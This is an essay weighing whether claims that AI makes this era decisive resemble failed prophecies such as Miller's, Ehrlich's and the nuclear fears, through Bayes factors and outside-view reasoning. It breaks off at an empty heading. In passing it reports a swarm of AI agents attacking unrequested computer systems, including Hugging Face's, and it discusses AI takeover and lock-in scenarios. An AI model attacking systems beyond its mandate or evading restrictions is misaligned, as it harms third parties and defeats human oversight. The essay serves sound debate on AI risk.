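# Do arguments that AI makes this era decisive differ in kind from failed prophecies?

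## What is claimed about AI, and which prophecies it is compared with

The pivotality claim is that what people do in the present period will largely determine humanity's long-run future. Some researchers, philosophers and heads of AI companies now make this claim about artificial intelligence. They expect AI systems to surpass human abilities within years or decades, and they think how this happens will determine much of what follows, for centuries or permanently. Religious, political and technological movements have made similar claims about their own times and been wrong. Judging whether the AI claim belongs with those failures first requires knowing what its proponents assert, because several milder statements about AI are mistaken for it.

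### Parfit's hinge of history

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He cited the speed of discovery over the last two centuries and the still greater powers that people would soon have over their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He argued that if humanity acts wisely in the next few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk in Oxford, he went further and said that this may be the critical period in the history of the universe if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, since only humans could then found a civilisation lasting billions of years, and "we could blow it, we could end it".

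These remarks do not mention AI, and the period Parfit had in mind was centuries long. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) found only one argument for them, which Parfit made in passing in the talk. It was that an asteroid or some other disaster could end human history while everyone still lives on one planet.

MacAskill then gave a precise version of the idea, that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He defines a person's influence as the good they could expect to do by spending one more unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Influence therefore depends partly on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have redirected the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a "pivotal" time but had little influence. The pivotality claim uses "pivotal"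 in this sense, so it leaves open whether anyone knows enough to choose well. It also leaves open MacAskill's practical question of whether a philanthropist should spend now or save.

### Time of perils and value lock-in

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that lead to the claim. One is the time of perils view, a name taken from the astronomer Carl Sagan, which holds that technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to handle them. On this view, extinction risk is unusually high now and will later fall to a low level. The claim requires both the high risk now and the later fall. If some later century will be more dangerous, then that century is the critical one, and if the danger never passes, humanity probably doesn't have much of a long-run future to influence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies this view to AI in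 *The Adolescence of Technology*. He borrows a question from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei expects humanity to face the same test within a few years, and thinks the odds are good if people act carefully.

Value lock-in is a state in which some group or system can keep its values in control of the future indefinitely, and it can happen without anyone dying. MacAskill associates the view with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who start from an AI system able to improve its own intelligence. In their scenario, each improvement makes the system better at finding the next, until, perhaps within days or weeks, it is more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its goals, or its makers' goals if they can control it, then decide what happens to everything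 within reach. In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a more general idea that does not require a self-improving AI. On this view, the decisive moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the values of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

The claim has since become less tied to a single event. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They start from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humans', and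 conclude that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human deliberation would not speed up to match. Had the twentieth century run at ten times its speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. In such a decade people would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, such as who controls the strongest systems, what rights digital beings have, and who owns resources in space.

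A change that is hard to reverse is not necessarily permanent. To support the claim of permanence, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ways a regime might entrench itself. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries, partly because people could copy them unchanged. Advanced AI might let people make binding commitments of unlimited length, rulers might shape the preferences of later generations, and a world government would have no rival states to displace it. Nobody has observed any of these possibilities at the scale required. Holden Karnofsky, who argued at length that this could be the most important century in history, singled out the claim of permanence in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) and called his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

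### Important, dangerous and soon

Without permanence, the claim is only that AI is important. Steam engines and electricity were general purpose technologies, meaning that they came into unusually wide use, prompted many further inventions and left a lot of room for improvement. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes AI as probably another of these, and separately discusses the possibility that AI could lock in some feature of the world, such as a totalitarian regime, for an extremely long time. Electricity changed daily life almost everywhere, and later generations still changed their governments and morals. AI could matter several times as much as electricity and leave later generations just as free to make such changes.

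A century can be dangerous without being pivotal, though the two are easy to confuse. If every century is equally dangerous, no single one settles very much, as a simple model in the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* illustrates. In the model, every century of human life has the same value v, and every century, for ever, carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, and the chance of surviving the next as well is (1 − r)². Adding up all the centuries gives the future an expected value of v(1 − r)/r. That is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Under the same assumptions, removing this century's risk altogether adds only one century's worth of value, whatever the risk was, because the risk in later centuries remains.

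Thorstad then considers the case where the danger is temporary. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and drops to 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger is permanent. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the gain falls back to about a tenth of a century. In Thorstad's analogy, someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should do almost anything to improve those odds, but someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do.

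The time of perils view depends on a reason to expect a short period of danger followed by lasting safety. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, judges the arguments that do not appeal to AI too weak to provide one. One argument that does appeal to AI is that it might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk. But that would probably be value lock-in, or close to it, so the time of perils and value lock-in arguments are less independent than they look.

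A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when a given level of AI will arrive. The claim that this era is pivotal requires both that the transition to advanced AI is near and that its results last. Someone could expect human-level AI next year but think its effects will be large, mixed and reversible, or think that AI will settle the future but not for three hundred years. Neither view implies that the present period is the pivotal one.

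### Where AI stands in December 2026

Proponents of the claim can now cite much more evidence than Parfit could. AI is surpassing human abilities in domain after domain, as Amodei (2026) puts it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, it has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Amodei sees this at first hand, and his company sells the technology. The same essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. All this is direct evidence about speed and danger but only indirect evidence about lock-in, since a feedback loop can be under way without its results being permanent.

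### The prophecies

A failed prophecy is a past claim, religious or secular, that a decisive transformation or catastrophe was near, which then did not happen as described. Critics compare claims about AI with religious, political and technological examples. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers finally settled on 22 October 1844. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in 1848 that a bourgeois revolution in Germany would lead immediately to a proletarian one. The technological examples include earlier predictions about AI itself. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

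Some prophecies were partly right. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his king to destroy the rival states at once because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin conquered them in 221 BC, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later, and other rulers have reunified China several times since. Li Si was right about the conquest but overestimated how singular it was. A forecaster could likewise be right that powerful AI will arrive but overestimate how singular its arrival is.

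### Outside view, inside view and the Bayes factor

Someone taking the outside view judges a claim by how similar claims turned out, without weighing the particular reasons for it, while someone taking the inside view judges it by those reasons and the evidence for them. In early 2020, a person taking the outside view of the new coronavirus might have noted that most outbreaks fade before they disrupt the whole world. A person taking the inside view would have seen exponential growth in the case numbers and worked out what a few more doublings meant.

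MacAskill explained in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, why he had become less sceptical about the hinge of history. He said that inside-view reasoners had been right about the coronavirus, solar power and the scaling of AI. He admitted that this comparison was informal, and that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, do not share many of his present views. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave the usual reason for wanting an outside view, that people talk themselves into things with arguments that merely sound good.

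The outside view requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a success rate, and the choice of class can decide the result. The success rate is zero if the AI claim is classed with predictions of the end of the world, but much higher if it is classed with forecasts of new technology. In his 2019 post, MacAskill instead compared this century with all the centuries civilisation might last, about a million on his rough assumptions. He then narrowed the comparison to the first tenth of them, because earlier centuries have more future left to affect. That gave this century a starting chance of 1 in 100,000 of being the most influential.

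Evidence then changes the starting figure, and the Bayes factor measures by how much. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds after it. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter mistakenly defines the factor as the odds on the hypothesis after the evidence.) In his post's example, people would almost certainly see signs that this was the most influential century if it were, so he sets that probability at 1. The probability that they would see equally persuasive signs if it were not is perhaps 0.01. The Bayes factor is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, so odds of roughly 1 to 100,000 become roughly 1 to 1,000.

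The result in the example depends almost entirely on the 0.01. MacAskill reached it by supposing that people in only one of the last hundred centuries would have had strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the hinge of history. He thought this generous to the claim, given early Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. If people in ten of those centuries would have had such evidence, the Bayes factor is 10 and the odds reach only about 1 to 10,000. Failed prophecies enter the calculation here because each is a case of people finding the evidence persuasive when the claim was false.

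### What would count as a difference in kind

Defenders of the AI claim answer with disanalogies, which are differences between two cases offered as grounds for not drawing conclusions about one from the other. Disanalogies are easy to find, but some, such as Miller's lack of a computer, have no bearing on whether a claim is true. Differences in kind, as opposed to degree, are harder to find, because they require a feature of the AI argument that the failed prophecies lacked and that makes a claim more likely to be true.

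Secular vocabulary fails the test for two reasons. Some failed prophecies were also secular, since Marx, Engels and Simon did not appeal to scripture. The wording of an argument also has little to do with its reliability. Restating Miller's calculation in the language of computer science would not make his prediction for 1844 any more probable. Secular wording therefore has a Bayes factor of about 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The novelty of the subject also fails the test, because although no earlier prophecy concerned graphics chips, most were about something new.

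A better candidate for a difference in kind would be a causal mechanism that outsiders can check piece by piece before the predicted event, provided that the failed prophecies lacked one and that claims with one come true more often. Earlier forecasters had many of the proposed features to a lesser degree. For example, Simon generalised from a handful of early programs, while Amodei can appeal to a decade of measured improvement. Under the definition, this is a difference of degree, but it can still raise the odds that a prediction is right.

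## The case that AI warnings belong with the failed prophecies

People have predicted for about a century that technology was about to destroy civilisation, and so far they have been wrong. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) gives the popular version of the argument from this record, which is that dire predictions have accompanied every supposedly dangerous advance. More careful critics try to explain why people keep making and believing such predictions, and conclude that the latest one deserves little trust until someone has argued for every step of it. They mainly target the warning that AI will soon exterminate humanity. That warning is narrower than the claim that AI makes this era decisive, since AI could settle the long-run future without killing anyone, but extinction is probably the reason the public hears most often for believing the broader claim.

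### A century of technological doom

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, set out the most developed version of this case in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He begins by asking when the public first feared that technology would destroy civilisation. The nearest match before modern times is Christian millenarianism, the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world. Landau-Taylor finds its psychological effects on believers remarkably similar to those of the modern fear, but he sets it aside because those believers expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia. His case therefore doesn't depend on AI researchers resembling preachers.

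Industrialisation did not bring the fear either. Benjamin Franklin watched early hot-air balloons, saw that air power would transform war, and hoped that this would convince rulers of the folly of war. From the 1860s, as trains and electric light changed city life, some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. If Landau-Taylor has this history right, the popular version of the argument is wrong to claim that every advance caused such fear.

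Landau-Taylor argues that the fear took hold only after the First World War, which ended a common belief in steady progress. Since then, he says, the public has been eager for stories in which one technology after another leads civilisation to destroy itself. But what people learned from the war about industrial weapons could also explain the timing, and Landau-Taylor grants that they reasoned correctly when they expected later weapons to be worse.

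### The life cycle

The cycle starts when intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to its conceivable extreme. They are usually right within their stated assumptions. Enough global warming would kill everyone, and so would radioactive cobalt spread over the whole earth. At this stage, only other intellectuals are interested.

Some of them then tell the public that the catastrophe could come within a decade or two. They use vivid scenarios and looser assumptions, which the scrupulous ones label as models or illustrations. Landau-Taylor places the mistake in this step from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", where writers say little about the practical difficulties or feed guesses into a large quantitative model whose output looks rigorous.

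Respected experts endorse the cause, and activists, journalists and novelists retell the story without the caveats. The public learns that serious people are worried but not exactly what they think. Landau-Taylor's most notorious example is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first set at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. In his view, the clock turns scientists' subjective feeling of doom into an annual media event.

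Then people wait for about twenty or thirty years. Most lose interest because enough of the vivid predictions fail, though nobody refutes the original argument or announces that the apocalypse won't happen. Only a few holdouts and some dated science fiction remain.

### Air war, famine and exhausted mines

In a House of Commons debate on disarmament in 1932, Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in 1945, said that "unless air warfare is restrained, civilisation will be wiped out". He wanted to put civil aviation under international control. In the same debate Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more than any other force to destroy it.

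The war came, bombers destroyed cities, and physicists built the atomic bomb, but civilisation survived. By Landau-Taylor's figures, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took only about a decade to pass their pre-war populations, and the war killed roughly 7% of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets.

The interwar fear fits the start of the life cycle better than its end. Attlee and Baldwin were right that bombers would devastate cities but wrong about how much of civilisation would be left, and people did not quietly lose interest afterwards. Most thinkers believed the war had confirmed the fear, and they transferred it to nuclear weapons. At first people expected the explosions themselves to end the world. From 1950, when the physicist Leo Szilard publicised the idea of a cobalt bomb, they feared lasting fallout over the whole planet,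 and in the 1980s they feared that soot from burning cities would block out the sun. Landau-Taylor argues that neither the fallout theory nor the soot theory held up. The mechanism changed while the conclusion stayed the same, which is his best evidence that many people were convinced before they had the argument.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, adds expert predictions of nuclear war to the list of failed prophecies. Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote in 1979 that a third world war was coming and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Within about a decade, the Cold War was ending with almost no fighting. Mueller considers today's forecasters cagier, because anyone who gives extinction a 10% chance can claim to have been 90% right if it doesn't happen.

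Warnings about overpopulation and resource exhaustion follow the life cycle more closely. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that mass starvation would come in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer simulation called World3 to argue that industry would use up its raw materials and poison the world with its waste. Landau-Taylor points out that food, metals and fuels are far more abundant now than they were then, and that rich countries have mostly dealt with smog, polluted rivers and acid rain.

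These failures differ, however. The date Ehrlich gave for his famine passed without one. *The Limits to Growth* expected growth to reach its limits within a hundred years, and decades of that period remain. Pollution fell partly because governments made industry pay for scrubbers and better landfills, which they might not have done without the warnings. Mueller's evidence has a similar weakness. He approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but if restraint prevented nuclear war, the danger may have been real.

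### AI as the latest case

The idea that artificial minds might be dangerous was familiar before AI researchers raised it. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* depicted a robot uprising about a century ago. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky and others added intellectual authority to the claim that such minds are coming soon. Earlier waves of optimism about AI had stayed among specialists, but this one reached the public, especially after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

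Landau-Taylor finds the usual careful qualifications at the movement's core. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long analysis of when transformative AI might arrive, and acknowledged that it assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" because that was simpler to analyse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, ends in one version with AI killing almost everyone. After readers took the title as a prediction, *AI 2027* added a note that 2027 was only its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky declines to give dates. Surveys of AI researchers do not impress Landau-Taylor either. He cites work by the forecasting researchers Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, which he reads as showing that predictions of events like the arrival of superintelligence carry no information. He concludes that taking away the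 models and the stories leaves a group of well-read experts who "just kind of feel a vibe that it's happening soon".

An episode in September 2026 matches his description of borrowed authority. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) noticed that hardly anyone asked how Hubinger had reached the figure. The US senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC that people would have to be morons not to listen when the experts themselves said such things. Ball accepts that Hubinger was sincere but objects that journalists and politicians treated an unexplained number as a finding.

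The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, traces AI warnings back to Ehrlich more directly. *The Population Bomb* offered rough calculations, World3 added charts and an air of objectivity, and *AI 2027* does the same for a new fear. In each case a quantity grows exponentially, and everyone dies unless people heed the warning. Recht says the predictions about AI progress that have come true were compiled from the plans of companies with trillions of dollars to spend, so he calls them "design documents, not forecasts". He means this as a criticism, but it weakens his parallel. A description of what rich companies are determined to build may be a good forecast because they are determined to build it, and no comparable spending was behind the famine Ehrlich predicted.

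Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which should be evaluated separately from the general pattern. He also accepts that technology's power to destroy increases over time, so the world must be closer to a technological apocalypse than it was in 1918, but this doesn't show whether to fear one in five years or five hundred. He grants that the failure of popular scenarios may have little bearing on the more rigorous arguments behind them. But because false alarms attract an audience so easily, he concludes that people should not accept a prediction of doom until its argument covers every step.

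He also writes that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation. He gives little support for this inside-view judgement, and it has become harder to defend since April. The writer Alex Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the group behind *AI 2027* forecast in November that an AI able to match an AI company's own researchers would arrive during 2027 if development continued on its current path. The life cycle offers no quick test. If the wait began with ChatGPT, the public should lose interest between about 2042 and 2052, and could do so whether or not the danger was real.

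### Visitors in robes

Landau-Taylor asks for a complete argument, but the programmer Maciej Cegłowski doubts that even a seemingly complete one should convince people. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and published on Idle Words, he imagines visitors in funny robes coming to the door to warn that a UFO will arrive in two years and humanity must prepare. After an hour their case seems irrefutable. But they also wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all the householder's experience suggests that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thinks the householder should trust that experience over the argument.

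Cegłowski bases this advice partly on his own gullibility. He used to drive home at night through the Vermont forest listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read crackpot histories and found each one convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing too. The histories contradicted one another, so Alexander concluded that his conviction was no guide to the truth.

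Suppose a gifted advocate would convince a listener nine times out of ten, whether the claim were true or false. The listener's conviction then has a Bayes factor of 1, so the conversation should not change the listener's odds that the claim is true. Many believers in superintelligence are "freakishly smart", as Cegłowski puts it, and could out-argue most people whichever side they took.

This is a reason to distrust arguments that the listener cannot check, but not to distrust every frightening argument. Cegłowski opens his talk with one that could be checked. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos took seriously the possibility that an atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, and they satisfied themselves by calculation that it would not. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because people understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He compares the modern understanding of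 minds to seventeenth-century alchemy, in which careful experimenters had some correct ideas but could not tell which ones were correct.

He also debates Bostrom's argument directly, listing the premises he thinks it needs, such as that minds are ordinary matter, that nothing caps intelligence at the human level, and that an AI would want to improve itself. Then he attacks them with about a dozen objections, many of them jokes. He argues that superior intelligence does not guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also argues that a clever mind need not be ambitious, since his own brilliant roommate mostly played video games.

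One of the more technical objections has weakened over time. Cegłowski observed in 2016 that AI was advancing by training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and that these networks had no part a system could repeatedly adjust to make itself smarter. Neural networks are still hard to edit in that way, but AI systems now help to build their successors without editing themselves, which the objection does not address.

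### Religion 2.0

Later in the talk, Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence a religion, in which committed atheists imagine building a God instead of starting out believing in one. The AI they imagine is all-powerful and all-knowing, and is either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how well its programmers did their work. He says believers feel they must act at once because the fate of the world is at stake, and that they need money. He counts four ways superintelligence offers them immortality, from medical nanotechnology to restoration from a backup copy if the world is already a computer simulation.

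He also recalls that under communism, the need to fix the world first was the standard excuse for shortages and everything else that did not work. He thinks AI believers do the same when they multiply a tiny probability by trillions of future lives and conclude that poverty and malaria can wait. This is an objection to how people set priorities, and it would have force even if the danger were real. Some of the religious features are also common in secular causes, since anyone raising funds to fight an epidemic will say that the matter is urgent and ask for money. The promise of immortality is more distinctive of religion, but many people who fear AI do not rely on it.

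Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was enjoyable to think about and completely impossible to test by experiment "given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revived the comparison ten years later but left out the qualifier about current technology. That qualifier matters because researchers can now run experiments on AI systems that pursue goals, evade restrictions and attack other computers. Such experiments cannot establish that AI will destroy humanity, but outsiders can check their results.

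### Whether climate warnings are an exception

Landau-Taylor includes global warming among the apocalypses that never came, while accepting that warming of several degrees would cause moderate problems. In another version of the view, climate change is the exception and AI warnings are the true successor to religious prophecy. Because predictions that the world will end have a poor record, the argument goes, anyone who makes a new one must explain how it differs and why the difference makes it more credible.

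On this argument, climate scientists have a record of accurate prediction. When researchers checked 17 climate projections published since 1970, all had correctly predicted warming and ten had got the rate about right. Climate scientists expect disaster to come from processes already under way, through a known relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature. People who expect a superintelligence to take over are instead predicting a sudden break with history, as are Christian evangelicals who believe the end is near. AI research also has a history of disappointed hopes. James Lighthill reported in 1973 that most workers in the field admitted to disappointment, and Japan's expensive Fifth Generation computer project ended in 1992 short of its goals. The hope of uploading minds into virtual worlds also resembles the early Christian hope of new and perfect bodies. Proponents of this version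 still think AI is dangerous, chiefly because companies use it to pursue profit at any cost, but they would put climate change first.

Critics of the comparison, some of whom work on climate change, replied that the same parallels are easy to draw with environmentalism. Anthropologists and political scientists have written about its apocalyptic themes for decades. The critics also objected that people who make the argument judge climate scientists by their intermediate predictions, such as the rate of warming, but judge AI researchers by the final catastrophe. Many intermediate predictions about AI have also come true, and progress on standard tests has often been faster than forecasters expected. Neither group's worst predicted outcome has happened. Most climate scientists do not predict human extinction, so their good record does not show that predictions of extinction can be reliable.

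Those who group AI warnings with failed prophecies replied that the resemblance lies in the details of the predictions, not in their gloom. They argued that climate change is gradual, while the AI apocalypse is a single event in which one entity remakes the world. That describes Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenario better than MacAskill and Moorhouse's, in which people face many separate decisions.

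The record of accurate predictions is a better reason for treating the two differently, but it has a limit too. Joseph Fourier described the basis of the greenhouse effect in the 1820s, long before anyone could have tested a forecast of warming. An early forecast based on his physics would have been right despite having no record behind it.

The geographer Stephanie Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, also denies that climate warnings differ in form. She argues that people who warn about AI have adopted the pattern of climate politics. Both movements describe a threshold with catastrophe on the far side, appoint experts to monitor the distance to it, and call on everyone to slow down before crossing it. For climate the threshold was the edge of a "safe operating space for humanity", and for AI it is a dangerous level of capability. Wakefield dislikes both movements and thinks their caution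 stifles experiment. Her parallel describes well how people use warnings to claim authority, but it does not establish whether the thresholds exist, and she accepts that both movements build on real risks.

### What would have to be true

The earlier failures count heavily against the AI claim only if the features they share with it predicted those failures better than the evidence specific to each case did. The famine Ehrlich predicted may have failed to arrive because he underestimated how much food farmers could grow. That explanation does not carry over to AI, because nothing in the AI argument depends on crop yields. Another possible explanation, which does carry over, is that his prediction was of a kind that spreads when an eloquent expert addresses a frightened public, and that such predictions rarely come true whatever they are about.

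For the Bayes factor to favour a false alarm, the shared features must be more common among false warnings than among true ones. Most of the features in the life cycle do not obviously meet this condition. If a catastrophe really were approaching, intellectuals could still show that it was possible, writers would still describe it vividly, experts would still sign letters, and journalists would still drop the caveats. Landau-Taylor offers no true warnings of the same scale for comparison, and could not, since civilisation has not yet ended. Quiet abandonment would be better evidence of a false alarm, but nobody can observe it until decades have passed. The remaining feature is the unsupported step from "possible" to "soon". It bears directly on whether a warning is true, and critics can look for it now, but they have to examine the argument about AI to find it, which means taking the inside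 view.

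## The case that AI arguments are of a different kind

People who think the AI argument differs from the failed prophecies want critics to examine its reasons and evidence. In 2020 it would not have done well. MacAskill, in a chapter on the hinge of history written that year and published in 2022, called the evidence for the time of perils and value lock-in views "merely informal arguments". They did not rest on data, because they mostly concerned future events, and in general they did not extrapolate trends or rely on well-understood mechanisms such as those of physics. Few critics had engaged with them in depth, least of all critics from outside the group that took them seriously.

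### What better evidence would look like

MacAskill started from an even lower probability in the chapter than in his 2019 post. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. By his figures, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. He saw no reason to give informal arguments much more weight than a good trial.

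He was also suspicious of the claim for a reason beyond its improbability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically unlikely, yet nobody doubts the order they see. But if the cards came out in perfect sequence, suit by suit, a sensible person would conclude that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that one lives at the hinge of history is like the perfect sequence, because it could also be explained by bad reasoning. People notice the importance of events around them more easily than that of events in the far future. Those who want more action on extinction risk, himself included, also have a motive to overstate it.

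Good evidence would therefore be evidence that bad reasoning seldom produces. MacAskill did not draw up a list of tests, but his complaint implies four:

- The argument starts from measurements that other people can repeat.
- It extends a trend that has already lasted for some time.
- It describes what would cause what, in steps that people understand well enough to check.
- Critics with no attachment to the conclusion have examined it closely.

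One argument in the chapter already met the first test. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which cannot last, because even 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. The present is therefore an unusual time, and people are more likely to come upon an invention that decides the future when technology advances quickly. MacAskill considered this the strongest argument for the hinge claim. But it shows only that the next few thousand years may be special, which is no reason to pick this century.

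### How far MacAskill has changed his mind

By his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill thought the evidence about AI put people in a "radically different position" from 2017. AI models were doing well on tests of machine learning research, which an intelligence explosion would require. Researchers had also documented rapid growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. He now had a reason to single out the next five or ten years, because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. This can happen only once, so progress towards human-level AI should be unusually fast while that growth lasts.

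MacAskill and Moorhouse based their case for an intelligence explosion on such measurements. These include an estimate that once AI research effort matched human research effort, it would grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human research effort. The complaint about missing data and trends no longer applies to the claim that AI is advancing quickly.

The evidence for permanence has improved less. MacAskill addresses permanence in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he now works. In one scenario, a dominant power trains an AI system to enforce a constitution, gives it control of the army and police, and keeps copies of the original to check that later versions have not drifted from their purpose. MacAskill isn't confident that anything like this will happen, but he considers lasting effects of some kind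 reasonably likely. He expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how much its possible outcomes differ in value, to fall by about a third this century.

A one-third share is less than the pivotality claim requires, though it would still be extraordinary for one century out of the million or so that he once assumed civilisation might last. But the estimate is his own judgement about institutions that nobody has built, and his scenarios are still informal arguments about the future. His opinion on the speed of AI followed the evidence, but his opinion on permanence has changed more than the evidence has.

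His practical interests have shifted too. The chapter concluded that people who want to do the most good should generally invest their money for later generations to spend. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), he and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss why spending money on AI labour during the intelligence explosion could be valuable. A donor who waits to do this is still saving, but perhaps for years instead of centuries.

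People who take the danger seriously have not all changed their views in the same way. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* sets out the time of perils view at length, told Wiblin in July 2026 that AI systems improving their successors would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

### Four proposed disanalogies

Defenders of the AI argument reply that earlier prophets went wrong because they relied on poor sources of belief, such as scripture, private conviction or a leap from "possible" to "soon". They say the AI argument relies on better sources, so those earlier failures are little evidence against it. They point to four differences: measurable trends, concrete mechanisms, expert endorsement, and the absence of any revelation or fixed date.

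Even a reader who distrusts the forecasters can check the trends they cite, such as how much computing power companies use to train their models or how the models score on a test. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on science questions that demand a lot of reasoning. Two years later, MacAskill and Moorhouse report, the best models outscored experts with doctorates.

Defenders also say they can explain how the catastrophe would happen. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that systems far beyond it will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would therefore be lethal. A critic can say which step fails, for instance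 by granting that AI will surpass people but denying that it will have goals of its own. Miller's followers could dispute his arithmetic, but it did not explain what would make Christ return.

Bensinger and colleagues cite a statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever among others, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They describe these three as the most cited living scientists in the field. Hinton has called a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years a reasonable figure, and in 2024 he put the risk above 50%. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

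This does not fully address MacAskill's complaint, because he asked for outside critics and the signatories are insiders who agree. Their support is evidence against a different worry, that the alarm comes from people who don't understand the technology. The title of Irving's essay also poses a problem for the claim that the argument can be checked. If the most important answers will come too late, some of the steps that matter most cannot be checked in time.

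The last difference is that defenders do not ask anyone to trust a sacred text or a vision, and many of them decline to name a year. Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, explains this reluctance in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*. It argues that it is easy to predict that AI will become dangerous but hard to predict when. When Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could see that they were possible and would matter, but he could not have known that the first would be ready to test in six years.

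### Yudkowsky's description of the method

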